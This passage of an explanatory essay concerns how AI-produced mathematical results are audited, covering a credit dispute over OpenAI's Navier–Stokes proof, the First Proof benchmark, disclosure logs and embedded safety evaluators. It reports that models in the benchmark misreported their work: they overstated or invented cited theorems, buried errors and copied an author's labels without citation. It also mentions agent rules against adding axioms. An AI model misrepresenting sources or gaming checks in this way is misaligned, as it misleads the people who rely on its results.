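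| 6 September | OpenAI finishes the Lean check and contacts the pair about a joint announcement | OpenAI |

Both sides therefore agree that the rumours came before OpenAI's effort. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the same on X: "We were curious if ours could do it too."

The accounts of how much people contributed are harder to reconcile. Buckmaster says OpenAI first told him that the model had been given only the problem statement. OpenAI's published account describes much more steering. Its agents could read a stored copy of the internet, and the group that succeeded had about 10,000 of them. After a smaller group of agents solved a version of the Euler problem without an outside force, OpenAI moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution. It used Codex to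 pass the best ideas between groups and switched the agents to a newer version of the model partway through.

Comparing the proofs doesn't establish where OpenAI's method came from. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI said the company's Euler proof used completely different means from Buckmaster and Alpöge's, but Howlett reports that its Navier–Stokes proof follows a method similar to theirs. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa originally developed that approach, so OpenAI's agents could have learned it from their work instead of from Buckmaster and Alpöge.

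Emails and internal messages from the first days of September could show whether the rumours named only a problem or also a method. Agent logs can't show this, because a researcher can hear something in conversation and then choose a prompt based on it.

Dated prompts would help test Buckmaster's suspicion of a leak. The official problem has four versions, A to D, and only C and D allow an outside force. OpenAI says it suggested A and B to some groups of agents and C and D to others. If the prompts from 1 September include all four, a leak isn't needed to explain the choice of a forced version. If C and D appear only days later, his suspicion becomes more plausible. It also matters when OpenAI decided to concentrate on Navier–Stokes. Its Euler agents needed about 50 hours, so if they started on 1 September, that decision came on 3 September at the earliest, the day Buckmaster says he wrote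 to the company.

The log of files and web pages would show whether any agent opened the pair's drafts and whether the agents had read Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's papers.

Neither kind of record shows what the model had learned in training. OpenAI says it accessed no specific user data to solve the problem. It thinks anonymised data from the pair's use of its products is unlikely to have helped improve its models, but it can't rule this out. Axios notes that OpenAI does not train on enterprise customers' data by default, and that people with personal accounts can opt out. An auditor would therefore start by checking the type of account the pair used and its settings.

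If these allowed training, the auditor would need a dated list of the training data for each version of the model. OpenAI has removed users' identities from such data, so the auditor would have to search it for distinctive formulas from the pair's drafts. A match would show that the model had seen the material, but not that the proof depended on it. No match would favour OpenAI, though the search could miss a reworded passage.

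OpenAI says it offered to show the pair all its prompts and, later, the proof. In the blog post *A Modest Proposal*, Peter Woit of Columbia University asks for public documentation of the agents, training data, prompts and dates. The prompts alone would show part of the method but nothing about the training.

The published evidence indicates that the rumours influenced what OpenAI worked on, as the company says. No published evidence shows that the pair's unpublished mathematics reached the agents, and it is still unclear whether it reached the training data.

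The two mathematicians could easily have deposited a cryptographic hash of their Lean files on 22 August. That would let them prove today that they had the Euler proof by that date, without having shown it to anyone at the time. OpenAI recognises their priority on that result, but another company might not do so in a similar case.

### How much to disclose

A written account of the work is the easiest form of disclosure. Mghirbi and Douglas (2026) give an unusually thorough one in *Kaplansky's conjectures fail for torsion-free hyperbolic groups in positive characteristic*. They separate what they took from OpenAI and other mathematicians from what is new, and say which ideas came from them and which from AI models. They list the rules for the agents that wrote their Lean code, including bans on adding axioms and on changing the file containing the theorem's statement. They also credit OpenAI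 for a possible route to one theorem that appeared in its model's reasoning record but was not pursued.

They also give the dates of their searches for earlier work and name the databases they did not search systematically, so a reader can judge how likely they are to have missed earlier work. Searches on 13 and 14 October found a preprint by S. V. Ivanov that already contained one of their results, and they acknowledge his precedence.

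Such an account still depends on trust. Readers can't tell from it which AI models were used, only that they came from more than one developer, or how many approaches failed. A full log would include this information, but publishing it could expose other people's unpublished ideas, personal data or details of security flaws. It could also reveal methods that a company has spent heavily to develop, or hidden cases that an auditor wants to reuse.

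A company can avoid most of this by publishing fingerprints and showing the log itself only to an auditor bound to secrecy. It can also reveal individual entries if the chain uses a fingerprint of each entry instead of the entry's text. For example, the company can show entry 3 in full and only the fingerprints of entries 1 and 2, and the auditor can still confirm that entry 3 belongs to the log. The logging program should add a long random number to each entry before fingerprinting it, because short entries can be guessed. Without that number, anyone could discover a hidden whole-number score between 0 and 100 by calculating the fingerprints of all 101 possibilities.

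A similar approach can protect private data. In the Navier–Stokes case, Buckmaster and Alpöge could choose the formulas to search for, and OpenAI could run the search while an auditor watched. The auditor would see any matches but not other users' conversations.

Trade secrets are a weaker reason for withholding everything. A company that announces a packing or a Lean proof may reasonably keep its prompts private, because outsiders can check the result without them. If it also claims that the system worked alone, it should let an auditor read the prompts or drop that claim.

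## Who carries out the audit and under what rules

No single body audits AI discoveries. Maintainers of record tables, journal referees and volunteers with fast computers each check part of a claim. They follow different rules, and different people pay for the checks.

| Who checks | What they check | Who bears the cost | What happens if a result fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record tables such as Packomania | The submitted object | The maintainer | The old record stays |
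| Formal archives such as Lean Pool | The Lean proof, its axioms and what its statement means | The project and its contributors | The contributor revises it, or the archive turns it down |
| Journals | Correctness, novelty and presentation | Referees, usually unpaid, and their employers | Rejection or revision, or a correction or retraction if the paper is already out |
| Preprint servers such as arXiv | Little beyond subject and format | The server's funders | The author can replace or withdraw the paper |
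| Prize committees | Whether the field has accepted the result | Mostly the journals and readers who did the checking | No prize |
| Volunteers | Whatever interests them | Themselves or their employers | They say so in public, and the claimant may or may not reply |

Maintainers of record tables have the easiest audits to carry out. A program that tests a packing of 101 circles only has to compare 5,050 pairs, so the audit mainly requires the maintainer's time. But being listed in the table doesn't show that the old record was hard to beat.

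Audits of formal archives have to cover the statements as well as the proofs. *Lean Pool* describes a collection of 211 finished projects, of which AI wrote 102, people wrote 70 and both contributed to 39. Automatic tests reject proofs with gaps or extra axioms. A language model also checked whether each formal statement matched the advertised result. These reviews typically cost about 20 cents at first, but six later ones by a newer service had a typical list price of $89. Nobody measured how often the reviewer was right, and the project later redesigned the service and then paused it. Old proofs also need maintenance. When the archive moved to Lean 4.34.0, 97 of its 191 projects at the time stopped compiling, and AI agents had to repair them.

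Volunteers have often been the fastest. They certified the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in a day, and the organisations behind Lean and Mathlib endorsed the Lean community's statement. Rubinstein ran his check on his university's servers and published the scripts and a dated log that includes the problems he met. But volunteers can ignore a dull result, and nobody has to answer them, as Stephen Miller found after complaining about OpenAI's missing citation.

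### First Proof

First Proof is an attempt by mathematicians to test AI systems on terms that AI companies don't set. It began with *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026), which published ten questions from the mathematicians' own research. They had solved each one in about five pages or less but had not published the answers. Unpublished answers matter because AI systems search the literature so well that a correct answer to a published problem may only show that the system found it.

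The organisers put encrypted answers online and released the key results on 13 February 2026, after giving everyone about a week to try. They took no funding, and none of them worked for an AI company during the project. Questions could still have leaked, because the organisers had tried them out on commercial models beforehand. By their reading of the terms, Google kept such chats for three days and OpenAI for 30.

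According to OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), the company used an internal model that was still in training. OpenAI posted attempts at all ten problems on 14 February and at first believed that its proof for problem 2 was likely correct. By 20 February, after reading the organisers' commentary and other mathematicians' analysis, it had concluded that the proof was wrong. It still thought that five others had a high chance of being correct.

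OpenAI disclosed that its researchers sometimes suggested that the model retry a promising strategy, asked it to expand proofs after experts had commented, and for some problems picked the best of a few attempts. Silicon Reckoner's *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI* calls this help strictly against the rules. The organisers later wrote that they had not enforced any rules in the first round. Whether or not the help broke the rules, the five proofs are stronger evidence of what the model could do with some guidance than of what it could do alone.

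Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* gives the February counts. The organisers published the June counts, except for the best single score, which comes from Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*.

| Round | System | Problems solved out of ten |
|---|---|---|
| February | Best public models, in the organisers' own tests | 2 |
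| February | Public models with extra software built by outside groups | 3 in total |
| February | OpenAI's internal model | 5 |
| February | Google's Aletheia | 6, one of them disputed |
| February | All systems together | Up to 8, some perhaps only in part |
| June | Best of four systems | 6 or 7 |
| June | All four systems together | 7 |

The problems changed between rounds, so the table doesn't measure progress from February to June. The standard of checking also changed. In the first round, mathematicians discussed the answers informally. Mohammed Abouzaid, one of the organisers, told Scientific American that the round had taught them how hard the results can be to check. The models would overstate a theorem they cited, or bury a crucial mistake in a tedious calculation.

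In the second round, described in *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), the organisers ran every system themselves and accepted only those built on publicly available models. Each system got ten new problems, had 24 hours and received no further human input. The organisers tested the problems in advance only through a service that retained no data, which meant leaving out ChatGPT 5.5 Pro.

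They then gave the 39 solutions random animal names and sent each to at least two of 30 specialist referees. A technical fault had prevented a fortieth solution. A solution passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. A solution with a gap failed unless the referee would trust a specialist to repair it and would not need to see the repair. Nature reported that no earlier test had combined research-level questions, problems absent from the training data and formal grading by mathematicians.

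The referees caught errors that a casual reader could easily have missed. On problem 4, which no system solved, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro quoted a theorem essentially equivalent to the one it had to prove and attributed it to an earlier paper by the mathematician who had set the problem. All three referees noticed that the paper contains no such theorem.

A solution could pass without being fit to publish. Three systems solved problem 2 by adapting a paper by Richard Schwartz, who had set the problem, and two of them even copied his labels without citing him. The referees passed these solutions because the mathematics was correct, though a journal would probably have rejected them immediately.

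*Mathematics in the age of AI*, an August 2026 essay, calls First Proof "an independent assessment", although its second round took unrestricted donations from Anthropic and OpenAI. The organisers spent the money on creating problems and grading solutions, including modest research funding for the referees, and paid none of it to their own editors or directors. The mathematicians who contributed problems promised not to work or consult for AI companies from March to September. The referees' blind grading and the published reports give outsiders a better safeguard than these promises alone, because anyone can reread a verdict that looks too generous.

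### More than 300 results at once

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems, produced largely by an unreleased model. *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (Information Age, 2026) reports that several have since been retracted or amended. The quality seems to vary enormously. The article reports that a colleague of its writer found one paper so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University said that a result related to the Riemann hypothesis would have deserved a Fields Medal if a person had found it, according to *AI가 수학 난제 풀자 술렁인 수학계⋯검증 가능성 두고 논쟁* (정, 2026), a Korean summary of a Wall Street Journal report.

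First Proof gives a rough idea of the work involved. Its 30 referees met for two days to grade 39 solutions, or about one and a half days of a specialist's time per solution. At that rate, the 722 papers would take one specialist about 1,100 days, or five years of full-time work. The true figure could be much higher, because First Proof limited solutions to 12 pages and its organisers already knew the answers. Ordinary refereeing is slower still, and Information Age notes that long technical papers can take years to review.

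Lean considerably reduces how much people have to read for the roughly 250 results whose code states the paper's main theorem, because they can check the formal statement and its definitions instead of the whole proof. For the other results, they still have to read the proof.

New papers also arrive before anyone has finished checking the old ones. AIAIAI.FYI's *Math*, a news aggregator, lists another set from OpenAI on 24 November. The set includes a proof about the fastest possible way to multiply large matrices, and mathematicians had not fully verified it a week later.

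OpenAI says it consulted an independent advisory group at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton about how to release the October results. 정 reports that the company also plans an independent advisory board of prominent mathematicians to look for ways AI can help research. It isn't clear whether this is the same group. Such a board could persuade OpenAI to release fewer papers at a time or to write them better. But nothing in the reported plan gives the board access to prompts, failed attempts or training data, so its role would be to advise rather than audit.

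### Disclosure, credit and the Riemann prize

By late November 2026, about half of new mathematics papers disclosed AI contributions, according to Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* The First Proof referees repeatedly found that AI solutions worked through the routine steps in great detail and rushed the hardest one, so a referee who knows from a disclosure that AI wrote an argument can start with the hard step and the citations. The statement "we used AI" alone is less useful, because it could mean that AI corrected the English or found the entire proof.

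Quanta also reports a dispute over who should get credit. Thousands of mathematicians have signed the Leiden Declaration, which asks that credit go only to humans. OpenAI signs papers as a company, while Anthropic lists its model Claude as an author. The declaration's approach would help auditors because a named person can answer questions about a proof and correct it, although being named doesn't mean that the person has checked it.

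The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, but in effect it leaves the checking to others and waits to see whether any problems emerge. Under its rules (Clay Mathematics Institute, 2022), nobody can submit a solution directly to the institute. A suitable journal or other outlet must first publish the solution, at least two years must then pass, and mathematicians around the world must generally accept it. The institute alone judges whether a solution has been accepted, and it doesn't have to explain its decision.

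Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis came without a full paper. If a qualifying journal published one in March 2027, the institute could consider it from March 2029.

The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), dated 4 December, calls the discovery and formal verification of the proof a moment of enormous historic significance. The institute does not dispute the proof, but it says the principles behind the prize rules concern "both correctness and the broad acceptance that flows from understanding", and it expects that understanding to take a long struggle. Martin Bridson, the institute's president, told the BBC that the rules predate AI, according to AIAIAI.FYI. The institute has not decided who would receive the money.

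### What counts as enough

For anyone who only wants to know whether a theorem is true, a formal check of a well-vetted statement is hard to improve on. Checking with a proof kernel avoids the mistakes a referee can make by getting tired or trusting a familiar-looking step. Years from now, a human referee's report on Alpöge's proof will add very little to anyone's confidence that the Riemann hypothesis is true.

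In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, published on 11 September 2026, 25 Fields medallists accept that AI can now solve major problems, but argue that companies harm mathematics by treating famous problems as a benchmark. Solving a problem is only a proxy for understanding, which is what mathematicians are after. The problem with exploited evaluators is similar. A famous open problem was a good test of understanding as long as nobody could solve one without it, but a search that aims only at solutions can produce them without understanding.

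The Jacobian counterexample supports them, since Speyer's explanation made further counterexamples easier to find, and verification by a kernel alone would not have done so. Terence Tao, who signed the letter, also helped lead the UCLA team that entered a system in First Proof's second round, so the letter does not simply reflect hostility to AI.

These two positions are easier to reconcile than they seem in the public argument, because a journal or prize committee can accept a formal check as proof of correctness and still reserve its rewards for work that people can follow. The Clay Institute is doing roughly that. Mathematicians will probably go on disagreeing about how to treat a correct theorem that nobody understands. Auditors don't have to settle this and only need to state whether they checked that a result is correct or that people can follow it.

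Formally checking or explaining a proof cannot confirm a claim about the AI system itself. After First Proof's first round, unreleased systems had solved up to eight problems and public ones had solved three. The companies with unreleased systems might have had better models or better software around them, or their staff might have supplied some of the mathematics. Google said that its run involved "absolutely no human intervention", but nobody outside the company could confirm this. Abouzaid told Scientific American that the organisers had to run any non-public model themselves, "because otherwise, it's not clear what we're testing."

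In the end, the second round admitted only publicly available models, and OpenAI was the only company whose own system took part. That made the results trustworthy, but they provide little information about the unreleased model behind the October papers.

### Evaluators inside the companies

AI companies have begun to give outsiders closer access for a different purpose, assessing the safety of their models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that six METR staff members would get access much like that of Anthropic's own employees. The company compares them to the examiners regulators place inside banks. It can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently,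 though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

The same arrangement could work for discoveries. An evaluator inside OpenAI could have read the prompts and training records in the Navier–Stokes dispute. Inside evaluators could also count the failed attempts behind a list of successes. Outsiders often can't realistically repeat the work. Running all four systems in First Proof's second round cost about $9,100 in AI model usage, but Buckmaster and Alpöge allege that OpenAI spent about $15 million on computing for Navier–Stokes, according to Information Age. At that price, an auditor's only practical option is to read the records of the original run.

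The limits on publication would matter here because, in a dispute about credit, the disputed facts may be the confidential ones, such as which documents were in the training data. A delay of a few months could also let people cite a false announcement, or invest because of it, before it is corrected. If the company sets the audit's scope, it can leave out the run that outsiders are asking about.

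A sensible contract would therefore name the claim in advance and let the evaluator publish, without the company's approval, a short verdict on whether the claim was confirmed, refuted or impossible to determine. The company could still redact the supporting details. The evaluator should also state how much it couldn't see, so that readers don't mistake a narrow check for a full one.

### Deciding what to audit in full

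Nobody can give 722 papers the attention that the Riemann proof received. The argument for reserving full audits for consequential claims is that a specialist who spends a week on an obscure lemma has a week less for a result that many people will rely on. An error in a lemma that nobody ever uses does almost no harm.

Cryptography is a priority. AIAIAI.FYI lists as a rumour a Washington Post report that technology companies are speeding up encryption upgrades after government warnings about an unpublished AI discovery. If the discovery is real, publishing it for volunteers to check could help attackers. If it is mistaken, companies are spending money unnecessarily. A small group of outside specialists, bound to secrecy, would be well worth paying to check such a discovery.

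People can't always tell in advance which results will matter. A minor lemma may become important five years later, when another proof depends on it. Auditors can therefore start with quick checks of every result: compiling the Lean code, testing the explicit objects, and comparing speeds with physical limits. They can then label the results that have passed only these checks, and look again when somebody wants to build on one.

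Whoever wants to build on a result has the best reason to audit it or pay for an audit. A company that announces a large release or makes grand claims about a system should pay for the audit, since it gains the publicity. It shouldn't choose the auditor or decide which results the auditor reads.

Auditors could also estimate how reliable the neglected results are by fully checking a random sample, such as 50 of the 722 papers. If all 50 were sound, they could say with 95% confidence that fewer than 6% of the 722 were faulty. If ten were faulty, readers would know not to rely on any of the others without checking it. Auditing 50 papers at First Proof's rate would take about 77 days of specialists' time.
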